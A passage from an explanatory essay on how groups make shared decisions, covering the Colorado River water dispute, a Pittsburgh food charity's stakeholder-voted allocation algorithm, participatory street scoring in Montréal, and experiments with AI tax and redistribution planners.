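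Logic can rule out some criteria for some purposes, and the parties can all discard any policy that does worse than another on every measure. Someone must still judge how much to give up in ordinary years for protection in a terrible one. If an analyst does this by choosing "worst case" from a menu of settings, the people who lose out may never learn that there was a choice.

### The states' proposals and the federal plan

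In 2024 Arizona, California and Nevada offered to cut their water use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, about 20% of what they used that year. They proposed that all seven states and Mexico share any further cuts, up to a total of 3.9 million. The Upper Basin states refused new cuts. They have no large reservoirs upstream, so a dry winter already leaves their farmers short of water. They also use much less than the Lower Basin, and say the compact entitles them to water they haven't yet used.

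The Bureau of Reclamation had outlined five alternatives by early 2025, drawing on proposals from states, tribes and environmental groups. KSL's *Bureau of Reclamation outlines potential Colorado River guidelines alternatives* lists plans based on federal authority, cooperative conservation and a "basin hybrid" among them. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) concluded that neither basin's proposal gave it an adequate basis for running the two reservoirs together. In the spring and summer of 2025, all seven states considered another idea, which became the Supply Driven Alternative, but they didn't reach an agreement.

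The draft environmental impact statement, which federal law requires before a decision like this, came out in January 2026. It ran to 1,600 pages and modelled 1,200 futures (McNeece, 2026, *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*). Reclamation didn't name a preferred alternative because the states were still divided. It named one in the final version in July, and on 21 August its parent agency, the Interior Department, adopted a framework based on that alternative.

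The framework sets wide limits for the next ten years. Lake Powell can release between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year, and the Lower Basin can face cuts of up to 3 million. The Upper Basin has only a voluntary target of up to 200,000. Interior will write new rules within these limits every two years. Short-term rules suit a river nobody can forecast, for the same reason that Scott favoured small steps. But they also prevent farms and cities from planning far ahead, and Becky Mitchell, Colorado's negotiator, said that "constantly negotiating every two years" would be incredibly difficult.

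For 2027 and 2028, the Lower Basin must cut its use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) shows how that cut is divided, and the last column below shows what the division would have been with equal percentage cuts.

| | Normal share (acre-feet) | Cut under the 2027–28 rules | Cut if all lost the same percentage |
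|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 (27.1%) | 467,000 |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 (10%) | 733,000 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 (16.7%) | 50,000 |

Both divisions take the same total from Lake Mead's users, so they would look equally good in a comparison based only on reservoir levels and total shortages. But for Arizona, they differ by nearly 300,000 acre-feet a year.

The rules also create a federal pool of water to offset up to 25% of the cuts to Lower Basin tribes. The Navajo and Hopi are seeking something more permanent. They have negotiated a settlement of the largest outstanding claim to the river, which would also bring billions of dollars for water infrastructure (Hager and Olalde, 2026, *Native American tribes came together to secure their rights to Colorado River water*). The four Upper Basin states are resisting the settlement because it would let the tribes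 lease water to cities downstream, probably around Phoenix. Leasing would give the tribes income from water they can't yet use, but it would also move water towards the Lower Basin, and the upstream states don't want to set that precedent while they are fighting over the compact.

Nevada sued three days after the August decision. Arizona's water department and the agency that runs the Phoenix and Tucson canal have since asked to join the case. They want Interior to redo the plan, arguing that it ignored the economic harm of such large cuts and misapplied the law of the river. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum predicted that the court would dismiss the case because the damage Nevada describes hasn't happened. In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

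The three Lower Basin states have been working on their own deal to spread the cuts more evenly. They sent a draft to the federal government in late November, and the deal is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Imperial Irrigation District, a farm district that has strong legal rights and is the river's largest user, is not part of the deal. Arizona's legislature also has to approve the deal.

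California's contribution is 440,000 acre-feet. The Metropolitan Water District, which supplies 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, had expected to provide half and farm agencies the rest. KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026) reported in November that Metropolitan had offered to pay the agencies, but they had not accepted. Metropolitan may now have to provide nearly all of the contribution. Imperial replies that it is already saving about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026 under a separate programme.

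### Did a shared model narrow the dispute?

Some evidence suggests that seeing trade-offs changes people's minds. In a workshop that the Lake Mead study cites, seven of nine water managers chose different policies when they could see results for four objectives instead of two. Like the San Francisco officials who ticked boxes in a spreadsheet, they learned what they wanted partly by seeing what was possible. But a manager choosing a policy in a workshop has nothing at stake, while a governor's negotiator has to defend the choice at home.

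The modelling also gave the parties shared warnings. Reclamation's team found that many things start to go wrong when the river's ten-year average flow drops to between 12 and 13 million acre-feet, and flows in the five years before September 2025 were in that range. Nolie Templeton, an analyst for the Phoenix and Tucson canal, told the Water Education Foundation that thinking in terms of such thresholds had resonated in her agency. She added that the method's answer about a decision is never yes or no, only that it depends.

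The two basins hardly moved on the main question of who takes less water. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) describes them holding to their positions through months of meetings and past several deadlines. The tool couldn't have helped much, because it leaves out how users divide a shortage. It also couldn't resolve the dispute over what the compact means. Burman says that in the ten years ending in September 2026, the Upper Basin failed for the first time to deliver the required 82.5 million acre-feet. The Upper Basin states answer that the compact forbids them to deplete the river, and that the weather depleted it. A model could estimate how much of the shortfall came from warming and how much from use, but a court would still have to decide whether the difference matters.

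The web tool probably narrowed the range of reservoir policies that a well-informed person could defend, and it exposed plans that looked good on average but failed badly in a drought. The states failed to reach a deal with it after reaching deals without it in 2007 and 2019, but they had more water to divide in those years. Nobody can rerun the negotiations without the tool, so it would be unfair to conclude from the failed talks that the modelling failed.

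It may also have made bargaining harder in one respect. A vague plan lets each side believe it will lose little, and Coyle's politicians could agree on emergency loans for much the same reason. That kind of agreement is harder to reach when negotiators can look up how often a proposal would cut their state's water, but an agreement they reach with that knowledge is less likely to collapse in the first dry year.

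The rules for 2029 and 2030 will give Reclamation a chance to add the missing part. If the tool showed how each division of a shortage would affect particular cities, farm districts and tribes, the parties could at least compare divisions as carefully as they now compare lake levels. Users with strong legal rights, such as Imperial, might object that this reopens a question the law has already settled. For a tribe with a claim but no pipeline, the tool would also need to count the water the tribe is owed but doesn't receive.

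## A food charity that let its stakeholders vote on the algorithm

The Colorado River states had no agreed rule for turning seven opinions into one decision. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, tried out such a rule on a much smaller problem. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have surplus food. A dispatcher picks a pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

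The charity wanted an algorithm that would distribute food more fairly. But donors tend to be in richer areas, so sending more food to poorer ones could mean longer drives for the volunteers, who can quit at any time. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe spending a year building the algorithm with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. They built a computer model of each participant's views and used these models to vote on where each donation should go.

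### How the models voted

The researchers described each option using eight factors, including the travel time from the donor, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood, the number of people the recipient served and the weeks since its last donation. Participants then saw computer-generated pairs of recipients and chose which of the two should get the food. For example, they might choose between a recipient ten minutes away in a fairly comfortable area and one forty minutes away in a poor area. Each participant made 40 to 50 of these choices in the first session, and 13 participants later made another 50 to 100.

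From the answers, the researchers estimated how much each factor mattered to each participant. A participant's score for a recipient is

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ,

where the xs are the facts about the recipient and the bs are that participant's weights. If a volunteer keeps accepting a longer drive to reach a poorer area, her weight on poverty will be large. The method assumes that people answer somewhat inconsistently, so it looks for the weights that fit the answers best overall.

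Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen people completed both a handwritten rule and a learned model, then chose between them without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new questions, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rules 78%, where guessing would get 50%. The worst learned model matched only 56%. One director of a shelter and food pantry rejected his learned model even though it matched 90% of his answers and his rule matched only 76%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

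When a donation came in, every model would rank all the organisations that could take it. The system combined the rankings with the Borda count, a social choice rule that gives points for each place. With m options, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none, and the option with the highest total comes first. The dispatcher would see the top twelve organisations and how each group had ranked them, then make the final decision.

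### Dividing the votes

All but one of the participants said the groups should not have an equal say. On average, participants gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They put the staff first because the staff run the service and know most about it. Nearly everyone put donors last, including the donors themselves, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The researchers split each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the six donors had fewer than two.

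These voting weights multiply people's opinions about where the food should go, unlike welfare weights, which apply to what people gain from it. The people who eat the food had no vote, but most of the models gave higher scores for reaching those in greatest need.

The groups agreed that greater need should raise a recipient's priority and longer travel should lower it, but they disagreed about how much. The staff gave travel time and the time since a recipient's last donation far more weight than any other factor, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. After seeing the volunteers' models, she wondered whether she had been hearing only from those who complained.

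Suppose a grocer has a carload of bread and three organisations could take it: a pantry two miles away, a shelter that has waited longest for a donation, and a pantry nine miles away in the poorest area. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone within a stakeholder group ranks the three organisations the same way.

| Group | Votes | Nearest pantry | Longest wait | Poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
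| Staff | 46 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Recipients | 24 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Volunteers | 19 | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Donors | 11 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| **Borda points** | | **111** | **81** | **108** |

The nearest pantry gets two points for each of the staff's 46 votes and one for each of the volunteers' 19, and wins with 111. If the staff had 44 votes and the other groups kept theirs, it would get 107 and the pantry in the poorest area would win with 108. The participants who chose 46% were giving a rough impression of how much say each group deserved, and few of them would have insisted on 46% rather than 44%.

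### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In the same example, the poorest area is the first choice in 54 of 100 votes, so it would win a straight majority vote, but it loses the Borda count. If the shelter is closed that afternoon, only two options remain, a first place earns one point, and the poorest area wins by 54 to 46. The closure reverses the order of the two pantries even though nobody has changed their mind about them.

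In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such defect. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one, and asked for conditions that sound modest:

- The rule must work whatever rankings people submit, and its result must be a consistent ranking.
- If everybody prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must put X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y must depend only on how people rank X against Y.
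- No single person's preferences may always decide the result.

With three or more options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions. Majority votes between pairs satisfy the third, but they can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks the options near, wait, poor; another ranks them wait, poor, near; and a third ranks them poor, near, wait, then two of the three voters prefer near to wait, two prefer wait to poor, and two prefer poor to near. No option beats both of the others, so the votes don't determine where to send the bread.

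The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking (allowing for ties) but gives up the third condition. Its defenders can say that the third option carries useful information. The staff ranked the poorest area below both the shelter and the nearest pantry, which suggests that they thought it a much worse choice than the pantry. But the size of the gap between two options depends on what else is on the list. Ranking policies on the Colorado River by their largest regret has the same defect. It matters more there because a negotiator might add an option on purpose, whereas the charity's list of open organisations changes from hour to hour for reasons unconnected with the vote.

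Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. The participants' models also produce scores, and the charity could have added those up to account for how strongly each person felt. But people's scores have no common scale. Ten points from one participant might mean as much as two from another, and somebody would have to decide how to convert them.

Ignoring the strength of preferences can be costly. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves a limit on the loss from using the Borda count in a large election where votes are partly random. The best option's total benefit can be at most

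β(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times the winner's, where β is higher the more reliably people rank what they value more above what they value less. At β = 1 the limit is about 2.2, and at β = 5 it is about 5.1. It may seem strange that the guarantee gets worse as voters become more reliable. But people who waver between two options they value almost equally will split their votes, and the split shows how close the options are. Perfectly reliable voters give the same ranking whether they care a little or a lot. These are worst cases, and an ordinary vote will usually do better.

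### The case for virtual democracy

Nobody could hold a vote on every carload of bread. Instead, models of people's preferences can vote on their behalf, which researchers call virtual democracy. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a version using answers from about 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car should save when it couldn't save everyone. They learned a model of each visitor's preferences and averaged the models into one that could decide new cases quickly.

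One argument for this approach is that people find it easier to judge cases than to choose weights. Most people couldn't say how many minutes of driving a percentage point of poverty is worth, but they can say which of two pantries should get the bread. Virtual democracy also preserves disagreement among stakeholders, because their separate models can form a different coalition for each donation. A single compromise formula would settle the trade-off permanently at the start.

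The models will sometimes mispredict people's preferences, so the voting rule has to tolerate errors. Kahng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the food project, proved in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) that the Borda count is robust to a standard kind of random prediction error, and that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities is not.

Suppose 55 of 100 participants rank pantry X just above pantry Y, and the other 45 rank Y five places above X. X wins a majority vote. Now suppose the models mix up neighbouring options a fifth of the time but never confuse options five places apart. Eleven of the 55 models will then rank Y above X, so X loses by 44 to 56. The Borda count puts Y ahead both times, by 5 × 45 − 55 = 170 points on people's true rankings and by 192 points after the prediction errors.

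This shows that the result is stable, but it could still be wrong. A supporter of majority rule would say that Y should never have won. The proof also concerns random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many voters. If every model is biased in the same direction, for instance because of how the researchers asked the questions, combining more of them won't remove the bias.

### Fairer than the dispatchers

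Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on the charity's records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. They compared where the dispatchers had sent the food with where the 23 models would have sent it. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
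|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without lengthening the drives. This was possible because the dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had dealt with recently, and weren't systematically choosing short drives over fairness. When current practice is this far from the best available, a better method can improve on both goals at once, and people have to trade one for the other only once no such improvements are left.

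The simulation probably overstates the algorithm's performance a little. It excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but a real dispatcher also has to find one that answers the phone and has room in the fridge. The test also can't show that the voting produced the gains. Picking a recipient at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, and the researchers didn't test a formula written by the staff alone. In the same year, Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) built a matching algorithm for the same charity using a fairness goal they had set themselves, and also reported a large improvement in fairness.

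The stronger evidence for voting concerns trust. All the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer, and about half came to see the charity more favourably. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after the other models showed her that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair. These reactions come from people who chose to take part in the study, and mostly from the 15 who stayed to the end, so they may not be typical.

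### What the charity uses now

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into service next. In 2024, Food Rescue Hero, which runs the software that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, released a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to research with Lee, but describes no individual models or votes. It isn't clear whether the voting version was ever used to decide where a real donation went.

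The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. The staff's models had weighted those two factors most heavily. The tool leaves out how needy the neighbourhood is, although every group in the study had wanted that to count. Food Rescue Hero says that local figures on food insecurity have gaps, and that using them would help some of its partner charities and not others. That is a reasonable concern, but WeBuildAI had used national census data on poverty, which could have served as a substitute in American cities.

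Hannah Ridge, one of the organisation's directors, reports in *People Over Algorithms* that sites in the bottom quarter for donations now have twice as many as before the launch. This is encouraging, but she gives no comparison group. Sites that had an unusually bad spell before the launch would probably have recovered somewhat without the tool, and the total number of donations may also have grown.

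The charities seem to value the dispatcher's judgement more than the vote. Shi, Zhi and colleagues (2024), two of whom work at 412 Food Rescue, write in *Predicting and Presenting Task Difficulty for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms* that experienced staff at most food rescue organisations know every detail about their donors and recipients and wouldn't look for an algorithm to match them. Ridge gives examples of what dispatchers know, such as a shelter that is overcrowded because of the rain, or a manager who collects her daughter from school at 2:30 on Tuesdays. This is the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, and no vote on general factors would include it. But dispatchers who relied on what they knew had sent 59 donations to one organisation and none to others, so a ranked list that they can override seems a sensible compromise.

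### Can a model speak for a person?

People don't always give the same answer to the same moral question. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. A model trained on one session will therefore reflect some preferences that people hold only temporarily.

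If the changes are random, many of them may not affect the Borda count's result, and the charity could also retrain the models from time to time. In the food study, one staff member's priorities changed with how she expressed them, which is harder to handle. She favoured short journeys when she compared pairs of recipients, because she was thinking about daily operations, but gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule. Asked to choose, she picked the model learned from her comparisons because she thought it better reflected what mattered in practice. With 15 votes out of 100, her choice could decide a close case. In the bread example, the winner would change if she alone moved the poorest area to first place and the nearest pantry to last.

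Eight of the 23 models belonged to people who had left the study early, in most cases after one session. Several participants said they had answered their first few questions inconsistently and worked out their principles only later, so these eight models may be the least reliable. Leaving them out would have denied a vote to eight people, most of them donors and recipients.

A vote can also leave out the people with most at stake. The clients who depended on the food had no models of their own. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought clients knew too little about how the service worked to judge its effects on everyone else, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. The participants were also nearly all white, and most of those who gave details had a degree. The researchers said they would seek out clients and minority groups in the next version.

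A group that has votes may still keep losing. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the averaging method from the Moral Machine work. In its model of a population with two groups, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases even if everyone answers honestly. The Borda count can be harsher on the minority. If 60 votes always favour the nearer of two pantries and 40 always favour the poorer, the nearer one wins every time, although its proportional share would be six times out of ten. A committee of people might avoid this by taking turns or striking a bargain, which fixed models can't do.

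A lottery would solve this for a decision that recurs many times a day. The system could draw one model at random for each donation, with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so the 40 votes would decide about 40% of the cases. A lottery would be a poor way to set the releases from a dam, because one draw could decide everything. The system could also follow a constraint, such as guaranteeing every pantry a donation at least once a month. Neither remedy settles how many votes a group should have, which is a moral question.

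The researchers also chose the eight factors that participants could vote on. They drew these from earlier interviews, keeping the ones that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They left out the type of organisation and its address for fear of encouraging prejudice. The scoring formula also limited what participants could express. Several preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, but the learned model gave size a single weight, so it could only rank larger organisations higher or lower. More flexible formulas that the researchers tried predicted people's answers less well because there were too few answers to learn from. Participants could get round this limit by writing their own rule, and the dispatcher could correct for anything missing. But participants could not vote on a factor that nobody had measured, even if they cared about it.

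Participants may also lack facts. To deal with this, they gave the staff, who knew most, nearly half the votes. But knowing more about how far volunteers will drive doesn't make someone a better judge of how much a hungry family matters, and the extra votes gave staff more say on both. It would be better to separate the factual question from the value judgment. The charity could check its records for how often volunteers turn down a 40-minute trip, and share that figure with everyone before they vote on how far to go for a poorer area. Discussion among participants, perhaps with an AI system as mediator, could also help.

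Participants could also exaggerate their preferences to get a better result. Lee and colleagues think this is virtually impossible, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations alongside 22 others. That is convincing for complicated schemes but less so for simple ones. For example, a pantry in a very poor area would gain from a high weight on poverty in almost every decision. Its manager couldn't gain much with three votes out of 100, but an organised group could.

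### Street scores in Montréal

Participatory design of AI has spread since 2019 but has no agreed method. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) criticized such projects for varying widely and lacking shared principles. Recent work in Montréal aims to provide those principles, and it treats disagreement differently from the food project.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a system that scores streets from photographs. Interviews with 28 residents produced more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street welcoming or not, which the researchers grouped into accessibility, appearance, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people then rated 120 images, and a model trained on their ratings scored about 45,000 images of Montréal. It predicts an overall score and a separate score for each of six groups of residents, so a planner can see when a street looks fine on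 average but unwelcoming to one group. On images held back for testing, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in the ratings. This measures how well it predicts the ratings of those twelve people, and other Montréal residents might disagree with them.

Residents also discussed the streets in small groups. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that they agreed more readily about visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed on others.

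In a second project, 30 community organisations helped collect 37,710 comparisons between computer-generated images of public spaces. The researchers used these to adjust an image generator to local tastes, then asked residents to compare its images with the original version's. Residents favoured the adjusted version in 700 of 2,100 judgements, favoured the original in 300 and were neutral in 1,100. The adjusted version was therefore preferred in 70% of the judgements that weren't neutral, but in only a third of all judgements.

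Mushkani argues that a neutral answer is evidence, because it may mean that the criterion depends on context or that a picture doesn't show enough to judge. The food project made participants pick one of two recipients each time, even if they thought both equally deserving. A participant's model then ranked the two as if the person preferred one. Allowing ties would have shown the charity which donations it could send to the nearer pantry without going against anybody's values.

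Mushkani is also concerned that officials often consult the public only after they have set the objective and chosen a supplier, when little can change. He proposes a standing group of residents that would keep a public record of which qualities people agree on and which they dispute, and could recommend that the city pause or revise a system. No city has yet shown how well this works. The food project's participants joined early enough to shape the objective but had no such role afterwards. Food Rescue Hero left neighbourhood need out of the tool it released, and doesn't mention consulting them about that decision.

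## Experiments with AI systems as planners and mediators

412 Food Rescue's algorithm only ranked options for a dispatcher. In four other experiments, researchers gave AI systems more to do. Three of the systems set taxes or divided resources among players, and the fourth wrote compromise statements for groups that disagreed. All four performed well on their objectives, so their lessons for a government depend largely on where those objectives came from and what the objectives left out.

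### A tax planner with its designers' objective

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each agent learns by trial and error to earn as much as it can with as little work as possible. A planner, which is also a learning program, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The agents change how they work in response to the tax rates, which in turn changes which rates are best. To keep this feedback from making the learning unstable, the researchers let the agents practise under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

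The economy had four or ten simulated agents and no human participants. The researchers compared the planner with no taxes, a simplified version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula calculates the best tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner set much the same rates. In the house-building economy, the researchers scored each policy by multiplying equality by productivity, and the planner scored more than 12% higher than the formula with four agents and 8.6% higher with ten.

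Part of the reason is that the formula treats each person's response to tax as independent of everyone else's. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder's income led it to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the poorest gatherers, who were nowhere near the top tax bracket. The planner outperformed the formula even though the agents found ways to avoid tax, such as shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets.

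The researchers chose the values in this objective. Multiplying equality by productivity implies definite welfare weights, though it may sound even-handed. Suppose four agents end up with 100, 60, 30 and 10 coins, and equality is one minus the Gini index, scaled to run from 0 when one agent has everything to 1 when all have the same. Equality is then 0.5, total income is 200, and the product is 100. Weighting the four incomes by 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2, from richest to poorest, and adding them up gives the same result, as it would for any four incomes. An extra coin for the richest agent therefore adds nothing to the score, while one for the poorest adds two. Some people would endorse those weights, but most would want to see them before agreeing to the formula. The product also leaves out the effort of earning the coins, although each agent's own score subtracts it.

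Zheng and colleagues also tested a second objective, the sum of agents' wellbeing with more weight on those who earned less. The planner again came first, but the Saez formula, which had often lost to the US-style tax on the product, always beat it on the weighted sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking depends on the choice of objective and on agents having only the responses the simulation allows. Agents in this economy can't emigrate, for example.

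Voters might not accept the learned taxes either. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this kind of research, reports that the original study produced marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. (The 2021 paper instead reports the highest rates on middle incomes, so the review may be describing an earlier version.) Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use as policy, and warned that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind an AI system's results. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declined to endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking.

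### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing an objective themselves, so they trained a program to find the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from the people living under it.

The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive an equal amount, either 10 or fewer. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund and how many to keep. The fund grows by 60% and is divided among the players according to a rule. If the shares are equal, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

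Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of his 10 coins and the poorer players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows what each player has at the end of the round under three standard rules.

| Rule for sharing the fund | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 13.0 | 6.4 |
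| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The last rule holds people responsible for what they do with their coins but not for how many they started with. It is the best of the three for the poorer players in this round. But the richer player would have done better to keep all 10 coins, and in the experiments richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poor, which left less money for everyone.

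Training a program on live players to find a better rule would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers first built simulated players. They trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games. Each network stands in for one player. It receives every player's endowment, latest contribution and latest payout, keeps a memory of earlier rounds, and estimates the probability that its player will contribute each whole number of coins from 0 to 10. The researchers checked the networks' predictions on games played by another 384 people.

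The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilots, what best predicted people's votes was how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment. The researchers therefore set the probability that a player votes for rule A over rule B at

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is the player's extra payout under A, divided by the player's endowment and added up over ten rounds. A player with 4 coins a round who gets 4 more coins in total under A has d = 1 and votes for A with a probability of 80%. A player with 10 coins a round would need 10 more coins to be equally likely to vote for it. Everyone has one vote, but a coin does two and a half times as much to win the poorer player's.

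The researchers then had the simulated players vote to choose the AI's opponent from a family of rules that includes the three in the table and mixtures of them. The rule based on the fraction contributed won, so the AI had to beat that one.

The planner is another neural network. In each round it receives the four players' endowments and contributions, and returns the share of the fund each player should get. According to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), training took 10,000 steps. Each step simulated 512 games under the planner and 512 under its opponent, and used the voting formula to predict 2,048 votes. The training program then adjusted the network slightly in the direction that would have won the planner more votes.

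Finally, the researchers stopped adjusting the rule and tested it on new people. Each group played ten practice rounds, ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. A rule's chance of being used in the last block of rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The researchers used data from these tests to improve the simulated players, and repeated the cycle before choosing a final rule.

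| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The AI's rule was close to the rule based on the fraction contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half their coins. Its lead over that rule was small, and in the most unequal games it got 47.4% of the vote, which is not reliably different from a tie. The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 per vote. They did less than the AI to reward poorer players who gave generously.

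### What a vote-maximiser does to a minority

The voting formula shows how such a planner can neglect a minority. Suppose that, compared with some rival, one rule gives three players d = 1 and the fourth d = −5, while another gives all four d = 0.2. The formula predicts 2.4 votes out of 4 for the first rule and 2.3 for the second, so the planner chooses the first even though it does much more harm than good. Once a player is almost certain to vote against a rule, making that player even worse off barely changes the predicted vote.

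The richer player in the game had some protection, because a majority that needs a minority's money has a reason to treat it decently. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everybody lost. A system that maximises votes has no such reason to look after the clients of a food pantry or a family without running water, because they contribute nothing that the majority would miss.

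Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny but think it is less acute in their game because, as in most societies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, similar to those in law. That would work, but somebody would have to choose the protections, which brings back part of the choice that the vote was supposed to replace.

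HCMD-zero, a successor described by Tacchetti and colleagues, removes another of the researchers' choices, the design of a rival to train against. It starts with a random rule, collects people's votes between two versions of it, trains a better rule on those votes, and repeats. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rivals that people had devised. This replicates the main result with a different training method, but in the same game, and the researchers still decided whom to ask and how to count the votes.

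### A pool that the players could exhaust

The redistribution game gives everyone new coins each round, so one bad round does no lasting damage. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case in which a planner divides a common pool of up to 200 units among four players, who each decide how much to return. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool. If no one returns anything, the pool is empty and the game ends.

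If players together return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%, the pool stays the same size. Starting from a full pool, they can then keep about 57 units between them every round indefinitely, whereas if they keep everything they get 200 units once. But each player would prefer that the others return the units.

The planner's objective was the total that all players took home over the whole game, with no direct credit for contributions or equality. Contributions mattered only because the pool needed them. As before, the researchers trained the planner on networks that imitated people, then tested it on new players in 40-round games.

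When the planner always gave equal shares, 5% of games lasted to the end. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could not rejoin. Under the AI planner, 65% of games lasted, and more than half of those still had all four players taking part. Players took home about 150% more than under proportional shares. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that here runs from 0 to 1, was just over 0.2 with the AI planner and just under 0.4 with proportional shares.

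The AI had learned to shut out players who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, and then to bring them back with a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. The researchers turned this into a simple formula. A player's allocation is

w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (share in proportion to what the player last returned), where w = (pool / 200)²².

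When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. It falls to about 0.32 at 190 units, 0.10 at 180, and practically zero when the pool is half full. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the AI, and the earnings were shared more equally.

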